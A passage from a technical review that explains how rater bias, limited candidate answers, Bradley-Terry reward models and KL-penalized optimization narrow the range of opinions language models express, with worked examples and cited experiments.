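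Raters favoured more typical answers, with an estimated α of 0.57 for Llama and 0.65 for GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival won about 59% of the time, so the bias is clear but far from decisive in any single comparison. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

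They also checked four other datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This check is weaker because the answers in a pair could differ in correctness. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's preferences, so its result suggests that replacing people with AI judges does not remove the pattern.

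#### From a mild preference to a narrower model

The bias matters because RLHF acts on it across all of a model's answers. With the reward above and a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When answers are equally useful, only the first factor distinguishes them. Since γ is greater than 1, answers that were already likely gain probability and the rest lose it. For example, if α equals β, then γ is 2. If the base model answers the question about car-free streets in the proportions 50/30/20, squaring the shares and rescaling them raises the largest from 50% to 66% and cuts the smallest from 20% to about 11%. A better reward model would not prevent this, since it would reproduce the raters' bias more accurately.

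The estimate of 0.57 applies to the average log probability per token, but this formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so the estimate must first be divided by the answer's length. For answers of 100 tokens, α is 0.57/100 and, with β at 0.05, γ is about 1.11. Using 0.57 directly would give a γ of 12.4 and greatly overstate how much the measured bias would sharpen the probabilities of long answers.

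Zhang, Yu and colleagues derived the link between the bias and narrowing mathematically, but they did not train one model on biased preferences and another on corrected ones to compare how much variety each kept. Comparing equally correct answers also doesn't rule out other explanations, because clearer or more complete answers might be both more probable and more helpful. A minority view in ordinary prose can be more probable than a majority view in odd prose, so a preference for typical wording need not be a preference for typical opinions. The study did not test whether raters prefer common opinions on contested questions.

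### What raters are offered

Raters usually see at most four candidate responses. If a model expresses a certain view in 20% of its answers, four independent answers will include that view 59% of the time. If SFT has cut the view's share to 2%, they will include it 8% of the time. When the view is missing, raters who hold it have to choose on other grounds, such as tone or clarity. The losses at the SFT stage can therefore carry over into the preference data, whoever does the rating.

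Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied how often candidate responses leave out values that people want to see. They used the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region.

The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, writing help or personal advice. Most of the answers differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular-rational ones. A person who tells a chatbot about a loss may want comfort that draws on their faith, while another may want secular advice. The second dimension runs from survival values, which put economic and physical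 security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, environmental protection and a say in decisions.

Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and chose one of four answers to each. Two answers represented opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, a tuned model. The researchers scored a choice of the secular-rational or self-expression answer as 1, the balanced answer as 0.5, and the traditional or survival answer as 0. They averaged each person's scores on each dimension. Preferences differed widely within every country, but the five countries had similar distributions.

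The researchers also had 21 tuned models answer the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational or self-expressive than the balanced one. In English, almost all the models leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. They leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values.

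#### What the 41% figure means

The study's best-known result is that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. The researchers calculated this by taking the lowest model score on each of two dimensions and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure is therefore a share of people, not the share of individual choices that the models would have satisfied.

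It also leaves out every case where a participant chose the default Llama answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Many people seem to have been content with an ordinary model answer, perhaps for reasons unrelated to values. Including these choices moved people's scores towards self-expression, but a substantial part of each country's population stayed on the survival side.

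Chance affects the human scores more than the models' scores. An American participant saw about 14 prompts on these dimensions. Excluding the default choices leaves between five and six, or about three per dimension if the prompts were evenly divided. With only three choices each, people's scores would differ widely even if everyone chose at random. Each model's score is an average over all the prompts, so it varies much less by chance. People probably do vary more than the models, but this comparison exaggerates the difference.

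#### Asking for different answers

A separate test avoids this problem by using only sets of four answers, as raters would see them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that when the models wrote the four answers independently at temperature 1, 60% to 80% of the sets had no traditional or survival answer. Their averages across models differ slightly from this range: 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% a survival answer, so 85% and 70% lacked one. Raising the temperature did not consistently help, because more random wording does not necessarily bring in different values.

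The researchers' remedy is negatively-correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by prompting a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The prompt did not name these values, so the models could already express them but rarely did by default.

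#### Training on similar and on varied candidates

To test whether this affects training, the researchers kept the rater fixed and varied the answers on offer. They paired PRISM's opening prompts with three sets of answers: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four deliberately different answers from one Llama model. GPT-4o played a rater who always favours the same value, such as tradition, and chose the answer that fitted it best. If all four answers were equally secular, the choice was arbitrary and a model could learn nothing from it.

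The researchers tried four methods on two sizes of Llama: ten examples in the prompt, SFT, SFT followed by DPO, and SFT followed by GRPO. GPT-4o then judged how often the adapted model expressed the target value more strongly than the original model (the win rate). A win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table shows the DPO results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Target value | Independent answers, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Deliberately varied answers, one model |
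|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Across all methods and both model sizes, training on PRISM's original answers produced small gains, with win rates from 49% to 65%. With varied answers, win rates ranged from 43% to 96%, and nearly every result improved. One exception was the smaller model when it was only given examples in its prompt and the target was survival values.

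This is the best controlled evidence that candidate responses limit what preference training can teach. GPT-4o both chose the answers and judged the results, but its errors should affect all three datasets similarly. However, the experiment does not show that varied candidates produce a model with a wider range of opinions, because each model learned to favour a single value. Switching a model from always giving traditional answers to always giving secular ones would not make it more varied.

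Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions about the same answers differ. The instructions for generating the dataset's preset prompts excluded politics, which limits what researchers can learn about political disagreement from these shared prompts.

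### Whether more diverse raters would solve the problem

More diverse raters could change which answers win, and the results from PRISM and from Ali and colleagues suggest that this matters to the people a small pool leaves out. But raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. GPT-4o simulated a traditional rater who was more consistent than any person would be, yet that rater's choices among PRISM's answers barely changed the models. Real traditional raters would be unlikely to do better with the same answers.

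How developers define diversity also matters. In the YouGov survey, people within a country differed far more than countries did from one another, so recruiting in more countries would not necessarily add many new preferences. Representative samples are also hard to recruit. The Community Alignment team tried to match each country's users of generative AI, but had trouble recruiting people over 55 and those with less education. In its American sample, 33% described themselves as left-leaning and 17% as right-leaning. If most people have typicality bias, even a perfectly representative pool of raters would pass it on to the model.

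Varied candidate answers are not enough on their own to prevent narrowing either. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on opposing answers can move a model's stance much further towards the preferred side than training on similar ones. If most raters favour the same side, varied candidates could therefore narrow a model's opinions more than similar ones would.

Another option is to collect people's own answers instead of their choices between models' answers. In such data, each view appears about as often as people hold it, whereas preference data record only which answer someone liked better. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that SFT on enough real survey answers made four small models' answers about as varied as the respondents'.

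## The reward model: how one score stands for people who disagree

A reward model turns the judgments of many raters into one number per answer. These numbers can still record how people divide between two answers, although critics often blame this step for erasing disagreement. The numbers lose information when there are more than two answers to rank, and when a trained reward model scores answers that no one has rated.

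### The Bradley-Terry formula

Most reward models use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows. The training loss for each comparison is

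loss = −log P(the preferred answer wins)

This is the cross-entropy loss from pretraining, but with two possible outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary of tokens.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer A and 20% prefer B. The average loss is lowest when the formula gives A a probability of 0.8, which happens when the gap between their scores is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Anyone who knows the gap can work out the 80/20 split from it. A 55/45 split gives a gap of 0.20, an even split gives zero, and if raters are unanimous, the gap keeps growing for as long as training continues. So for two answers, a well-fitted reward model trained on pooled judgments can distinguish full agreement from an even split, contrary to what *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues.

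Developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which discards the split before training. If three people rate each pair, a population split 80/20 in favor of A produces a majority for A about 90% of the time, and the reward gap between A and B grows from 1.39 to 2.15. With enough raters per pair, even a 55/45 split produces training labels that favor A almost every time.

### What a score gap leaves out

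An 80/20 split could mean that a fifth of people always prefer B, or that everyone is unsure and picks B one time in five. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that repeat judgments can separate these cases. Two randomly chosen raters disagree 32% of the time in both cases. But when asked again, people who always prefer the same answer repeat their choice, while equally unsure people contradict their earlier choice 32% of the time. If each person judges a pair only once, the two populations produce the same data and the same reward model.

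Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose this information lowers satisfaction by one point for 80% of users and raises it by ten points for the other 20%. Mentioning the grant then raises average satisfaction by 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit, however many comparisons it has.

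### Three answers and the Borda count

With two answers, the gap between their scores can match any split in people's preferences short of unanimity. Three answers form three pairs but have only two independent score gaps, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Twenty answers form 190 pairs but have only 19 independent gaps. When people disagree, the scores usually can't match the split on every pair.

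Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences a judgment but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They proved that Bradley-Terry training on data with hidden context ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

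*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a short proof that the loss-minimizing scores rank answers by their actual average win rates. If the scores predict too low an average win rate for an answer, raising its score reduces the loss, and if they predict too high a rate, lowering the score does. At the minimum, the predicted and actual averages are therefore equal for every answer. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, it then also means a higher actual one.

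The question about car-free streets shows how this can go against a majority. Answer A supports broad expansion, B supports expansion with exemptions, and C supports the current rules. Suppose 55% of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: expand broadly | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
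| B: expand with exemptions | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C: keep the current rules | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to both alternatives. If C's score is set to 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.99 for A and 1.52 for B. These scores predict that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do. They also predict that 82% prefer B to C, but everyone does.

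Suppose that in a second population 63% prefer B to A, 73% prefer A to C and 82% prefer B to C. The average win rates are the same as in the first population, so the reward model learns exactly the same scores. The scores alone therefore can't show whether most people prefer B to each alternative, as they do here, or whether B is a compromise that most would give up for A, as in the first population.

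A developer may want an assistant to choose a compromise like B, which nobody in the example ranks last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues say that the Borda count rewards options that are widely acceptable over options with strong support. Critics object that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. On contested questions, that could give cautious middle positions higher scores than the positions people argue for.

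#### How the other candidates change the winner

Without C, the reward model would score A above B by 0.20. Including C can move B to the top, even though nobody ranks C first. In this example, B scores highest if C makes up more than 10% of the candidate responses, and A does if C makes up less. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore change which of the other views scores highest by making an unpopular view rare among the candidates.

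Repeated answers can have a similar effect. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out that language models often write many paraphrases of one answer, and that the number of paraphrases can affect a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores. The scores then reflect how often the language model wrote each answer as well as what people prefer.

Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the 55% who prefer A falsely claimed to like B least, B's sum would fall to 0.90 and A would win with 1.10.

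Labelling each pair with the majority's choice produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A beats both rivals, so it would come first. This ranking follows the majority, but it is the same ranking that would result if the 55% were everyone.

#### How far the theorem applies

The theorem assumes that every pair is compared an unlimited number of times and that training can set each answer's score freely. Real reward models see few comparisons and have to score new answers, so the theorem describes a tendency, not exact behaviour. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if only one person labels each comparison. The data then record no disagreement on any pair, though the one label may differ from what most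 people would choose.

To test the effect of mixed judgments, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained three reward models on Anthropic's HH dataset, one on its helpfulness comparisons, one on its harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They then gave the models pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. The combined model fell between the two standards, and nothing in its scores showed that they conflicted. The conflict came from different instructions to raters, so this doesn't show how reward models handle conflicting opinions.

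### How reward models score answers that divide people

In theory, a reward model trained on every rater's judgment should give similar scores to two answers that split people evenly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on real reward models in *Diverging Preferences*, using the individual judgments behind two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where all preferences were slight.

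Most of these disagreements were not about opinions, so the study tests how reward models handle disagreement in general. In the examples the researchers analysed by hand, the length of the responses played a part in 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and unclear prompts played a part in about a fifth in each dataset.

The researchers trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B, some on majority labels and some on every rater's label, and tested each on 500 new pairs. They also tested two larger existing reward models on MultiPref. If the gap between a pair's two scores reflected disagreement, pairs that divide raters would tend to have small gaps. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen other pair. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

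| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.494 | not tested |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.400 | not tested |

All of the reward models, including those trained on every label, did slightly worse than chance at recognizing which new pairs would divide people. Training on every label did make the models less confident overall. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the models' average probability for the answer they scored higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

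This is consistent with the ln 4 calculation, which describes a pair whose split the reward model has learned. For a new pair, the model must predict the split from the text, and these models chose a given rater's preferred answer only 64% to 68% of the time. A small gap between scores can also mean either that raters are closely divided or that nobody has a preference.

Reward models can recover some of the missing information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. At identifying answers that divide people, the best ones scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, so the text contains only weak clues about disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that ratings often form separate clusters instead of varying slightly around an average. If half of raters give an answer 1 out of 5 and half give it 5, its average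 is 3, the same as an answer that everyone rates 3.

#### AI judges

Replacing the reward model with a language model that compares two answers did not solve the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recorded how often such a model chose one answer instead of declaring a tie.

| How people judged the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
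| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was about as decisive when people strongly disagreed as when they agreed. When people disagreed over whether a chatbot should comply with a request, the judge favoured complying in 68% of cases and refusing in 18%. For ambiguous prompts, it scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked the user to clarify. This preference could encourage Overton pluralism within a reply, although the prompts were ambiguous, not controversial.

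#### More raters per answer

With only three to five raters, a split may just reflect who happened to take part. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 judgments per item. They took 50 open-ended prompts from real conversations with chatbots and had people rate 15 answers to each prompt on a scale of 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. People also compared 10 pairs of answers per prompt, for another 12,500 judgments. They then measured how closely the scores of six leading reward models and four AI judges followed people's average ratings.

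The correlations fell substantially where raters disagreed most and among answers that people rated about equally good. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models are poorly calibrated on such answers and can overvalue one of several equally good ones.

Part of the fall would occur even with an excellent reward model. When answers have nearly the same average rating, any score has little real variation to follow. The averages are also less reliable when raters disagree. If 25 people's ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average has a standard error of about 0.28, and an error of that size could easily change the order of similar answers. The study is good evidence that reward scores are a poor guide on disputed answers, but weaker evidence that flaws in the reward models are the cause.

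### Whose opinions get higher scores

A single ranking has to favour some opinions over others. To test whose opinions reward models favour, Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave survey questions to seven open models in 2024. Each model scored every possible answer to each question. Elle then turned the scores into percentages with an exponential formula like Bradley-Terry's and compared them with people's answers. On questions built from PRISM, the models' match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

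A reward model whose scores barely differ produces nearly equal percentages for each answer, and the survey research found that equal percentages are often close to how people's answers are split. A high overall match may therefore reflect small score differences rather than anything the model learned about public opinion.

The models agreed more on which groups they matched best. On 493 OpinionQA questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67. They were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high. This ordering could partly reflect an artifact that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in language models, where near-random answers seem to match whichever groups are most evenly divided.

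Elle also tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups. Each prompt contained a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or the group trait stated as the answer to a survey question. The effects were statistically significant but small (effect sizes of 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064), and most models matched the groups better without the prompts. If this holds in ordinary conversations, a language model may gain little reward for adapting its answer to a user's stated perspective.

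Survey results from reward models call for caution because survey questions differ from the conversations the models learn from, and Elle checked the effect of format on only one question. A newer study, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), found that format can matter a lot. On one set of ethical comparisons, five reward models scored between 0.42 and 0.59 with the original prompt and between 0.69 and 0.79 with an instruction suited to the task.

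At least one newer reward model does change its scores depending on who the user is. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the demographic details in a prompt and kept the answer identical. The reward model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork, gave systematically higher scores when the prompt described the person as white or male. It also favoured answers tailored to the prompt. Sensitivity to the user can therefore introduce bias as well as improve representation.

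#### Values that do not come from the raters

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and that starting model can influence the scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

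An earlier study by the same group compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Llama version gave its top score to "Freedom" and the Gemma version to "Love". Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical data and found that the difference persisted. Even perfectly representative raters therefore don't fully determine a reward model's values. However, one-word replies don't show how these values affect scores for full answers to political questions.

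Jiang and colleagues found that models from different developers give very similar answers, even though this inheritance should make them less alike. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 25 models. Answers to the same prompt from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

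Reward models that score responses similarly could contribute to this similarity, but the study did not test what causes it. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and training on other models' output as possible explanations. Many of the prompts were creative requests, so the similarity may not extend to opinions.

### What the reward model adds to the narrowing

A reward model scores every answer it receives without removing any, and two views with similar support can get similar scores. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on local issues. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who could accept more than one answer. At least two answers had majority approval for 79% of the prompts. This figure mostly reflects how readily people accepted answers, since they accepted 65% overall and random approval at that rate would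 produce about 80%. Chua and colleagues warn that keeping only the winner discards the other acceptable answers, but a reward model can avoid this by giving the runner-up nearly the same score.

Much of what is wrong with the scores comes from earlier steps. The reward model learns the raters' taste for typical text, and it can't raise the score of a view the language model never expresses. If developers keep only majority labels, the reward model never receives the minority's judgments.

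The reward model contributes to the narrowing by replacing many people's rankings with a single ranking for everyone. Where people disagree, that ranking can favour a compromise over the majority's choice, and it doesn't record the disagreement. The reward model may also add values from the language model it was built on. DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same pooling problem because it fits the same Bradley-Terry formula to the same comparisons.

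None of these studies trained language models on different ways of combining judgments and then measured their range of opinions, so the size of this contribution is unknown.

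## The optimization: how a modest majority becomes a near-certain answer

A well-fitted reward model can record that 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, yet a language model trained on its scores can still give the majority's answer almost every time. How often it does so depends mostly on β, the strength of the KL penalty.

### The best possible model under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability for it, and r(y) its reward score. RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

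Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The KL divergence is Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so the whole objective equals

−β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The product π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to one over all the answers. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. The model that maximizes the objective therefore gives each answer its reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

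*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats this formula as Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs on new evidence. The reference model's probabilities are the starting beliefs, and exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence for each answer. A smaller β makes the same difference in reward count for more.

### From a split among raters to the model's odds

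For two answers A and B, Z cancels out of the odds:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If a share p of raters prefers A, a well-fitted Bradley-Terry reward model has a score gap of ln(p/(1−p)). Putting that gap into the formula gives

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × (p/(1−p))^(1/β)

This is the central result of *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), and it also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum. According to the paper, developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. In Bayesian terms, a β of 0.1 counts the raters' verdict ten times, as if ten independent tests had each favoured A by the same odds.

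The table shows how often the best possible model would give the majority's answer if the reference model found both answers equally likely.

| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55/45 | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With β at 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. With β at 0.1, an 80/20 split becomes odds of about a million to one (4 to the tenth power) in the majority's favor. A user would have to ask more than 700,000 times to have an even chance of seeing the minority's answer. A 55/45 split shifts less, but the minority's share still falls from 45% to 12%.

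Earlier steps can strengthen this effect. If developers keep only the majority choice of three raters, a 55/45 split becomes 57/43 in the reward model's training data, and the tuned model then gives the majority's answer 95% of the time instead of 88%.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the same effect makes a model's wording repetitive, because it would pick one of two equally good synonyms nearly every time. The formula doesn't support this for a perfect tie, since an even split in preferences leaves the reference model's odds unchanged. But a 51/49 preference is enough to produce the effect if β is 0.01.

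#### More than two answers

The result also holds for several answers if one set of scores can fit all the preferences between them. The model then raises each answer's share of first choices to the power 1/β. With equal reference probabilities and β at 0.1, the 50/30/20 split on car-free streets becomes 99.4%, 0.6% and 0.01%.

The optimization step amplifies whichever answer the reward model ranks first, which may not be the majority's choice when no set of scores fits the raters' preferences. In the example where 55% of raters put broad expansion first but the compromise had the highest score, the best possible model would give the compromise about 99.5% of the time.

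Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The powers of 10 and 100 therefore apply only if the scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale. If a developer rescales the scores before training, the same β gives a different power.

### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, which sounds odd for a term that holds the model close to its starting point. Their reasoning is that the penalty does two jobs with one coefficient:

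−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β × entropy(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The entropy part rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers. The other part rewards it for giving answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. The model can reproduce the raters' split only if the entropy part has a weight of 1, but a developer who sets β to 1 also ties the model much more tightly to the reference model.

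Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the model that maximizes reward always gives the highest-scoring answer, so even a 51/49 split becomes 100/0. They note that this would happen even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly and training had tried every possible answer. They also list earlier experiments in translation, summarization, dialogue and other tasks in which maximizing reward made output less fluent and less varied.

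*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure towards one answer, and that the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. This seems more accurate than blaming the penalty. Slocum and colleagues have shown that the penalty is too weak at its usual settings to preserve a split, and that strengthening it has a drawback, but they have not shown that it pushes the model towards the majority.

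*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under a KL penalty, every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. This is a formal argument that the penalty prevents collapse, but the proof still allows an answer's probability to fall to one in a million.

Developers have good reason to set β low. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a polite answer to a rude one, and the reference model is equally likely to give either. With β at 1, the tuned model would still be rude 5% of the time. With β at 0.1, it would be rude about once in six trillion answers. Developers want this for rudeness, but the same β also applies to questions on which 5% of people hold a different view.

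### What the reference model contributes

The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a term based on the raters' preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a tuned model can therefore misrepresent the raters even with β at 1 and a perfect reward model. Suppose the reference model gives A 90% of the time and B the other 10%, but 70% of raters prefer B. The tuned model's odds in favour of A are then 9 × 3/7, so it gives A 79% of the time.

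In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the reference model's probability for an answer is practically zero, and no realistic number of favourable judgments will bring the answer back. SFT can cause a milder version of this. If it has cut one of two views to 1% and raters are evenly divided, preference tuning leaves that view at 1%. At β = 0.1, about 61% of raters would have to prefer that view for the model to give both equally often.

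Xiao and colleagues looked for such imbalances in two models, Llama 2 7B and the older OPT 1.3B. They generated pairs of answers to the same prompts and compared how likely the reference model was to write each one. In most pairs, one answer was overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is the reason, because each additional word multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one.

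The finding compares single texts, so it doesn't measure the probability of an opinion, which is the total over all its wordings. A long answer in favour of car-free streets may be far less probable than a short one against them, but there are also far more ways to write a long answer.

#### Other ways of measuring distance

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two models matters. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over the new model's answers and only lightly penalizes it for dropping answers the reference model gave. The reverse, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's answers and penalizes those omissions more heavily, so it seems the natural remedy for the narrowing.

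Reversing the KL penalty helps, but it doesn't preserve the 80/20 split. GX-Chen and colleagues argue in *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse* (2026) that, under common settings, the optimal policy concentrates on a narrow set of answers whichever direction of KL is used. For example, with equal reference probabilities and β at 0.1, the usual penalty leaves the minority's answer one chance in a million. The reversed penalty raises that to 3.5%, which is still far below the minority's 20% share.

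Xiao and colleagues reach a related conclusion for a broad family of distance measures. Replacing KL with another measure from this family doesn't remove the bias, because the reference model's preferences still affect the result.

### An experiment with known mixtures of opinion

All of this describes an ideal model after perfect training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mix of opinions in their training sets to find out what real training does to a known split.

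They took OpinionQA questions on which two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans (200 questions), college graduates and people with at most a high school education (156), and evangelical Protestants and everyone else (104). They set aside half of the questions for testing and had a language model write 25 variants of each remaining question. Then they labelled each variant with one group's answer or the other's, varying the first group's share of the labels from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

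Liu and colleagues trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) along five separate paths, all starting with SFT. One path ended there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. The last stage of each path used the mixture under test, and any earlier stages used a balanced mixture. The mixture determined how often each group's answer was preferred in DPO or rewarded in GRPO. DPO used a β of 0.1, and GRPO had no KL penalty.

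The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group's most common answer, leaving out answers that match neither group's. Amplification is how far that score exceeds the first group's share of the training examples. If 70% of the examples are Democratic and the model's agreement score with Democrats is 85%, the amplification is 15 points. The table averages the results over the three models and the three pairs of groups. Its last column gives the models' confidence after training on a balanced mixture, where 0 means equal probability for every option and 1 means certainty.

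| Training path | Amplification, trained questions | Amplification, new questions | Confidence, balanced mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 | under 0.25 |
| SFT, DPO | +17 | −7 | about 0.7 |
| SFT, GRPO | +9 | −8 | about 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4 | −10 | over 0.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +13 | −9 | nearly 0.8 |

On the questions the training covered, all five paths exaggerated the imbalance, and those ending in GRPO did so least. Only one of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and path had a negative score. On new questions, the models also moved towards the group with more examples, but usually by less than the mixture would imply.

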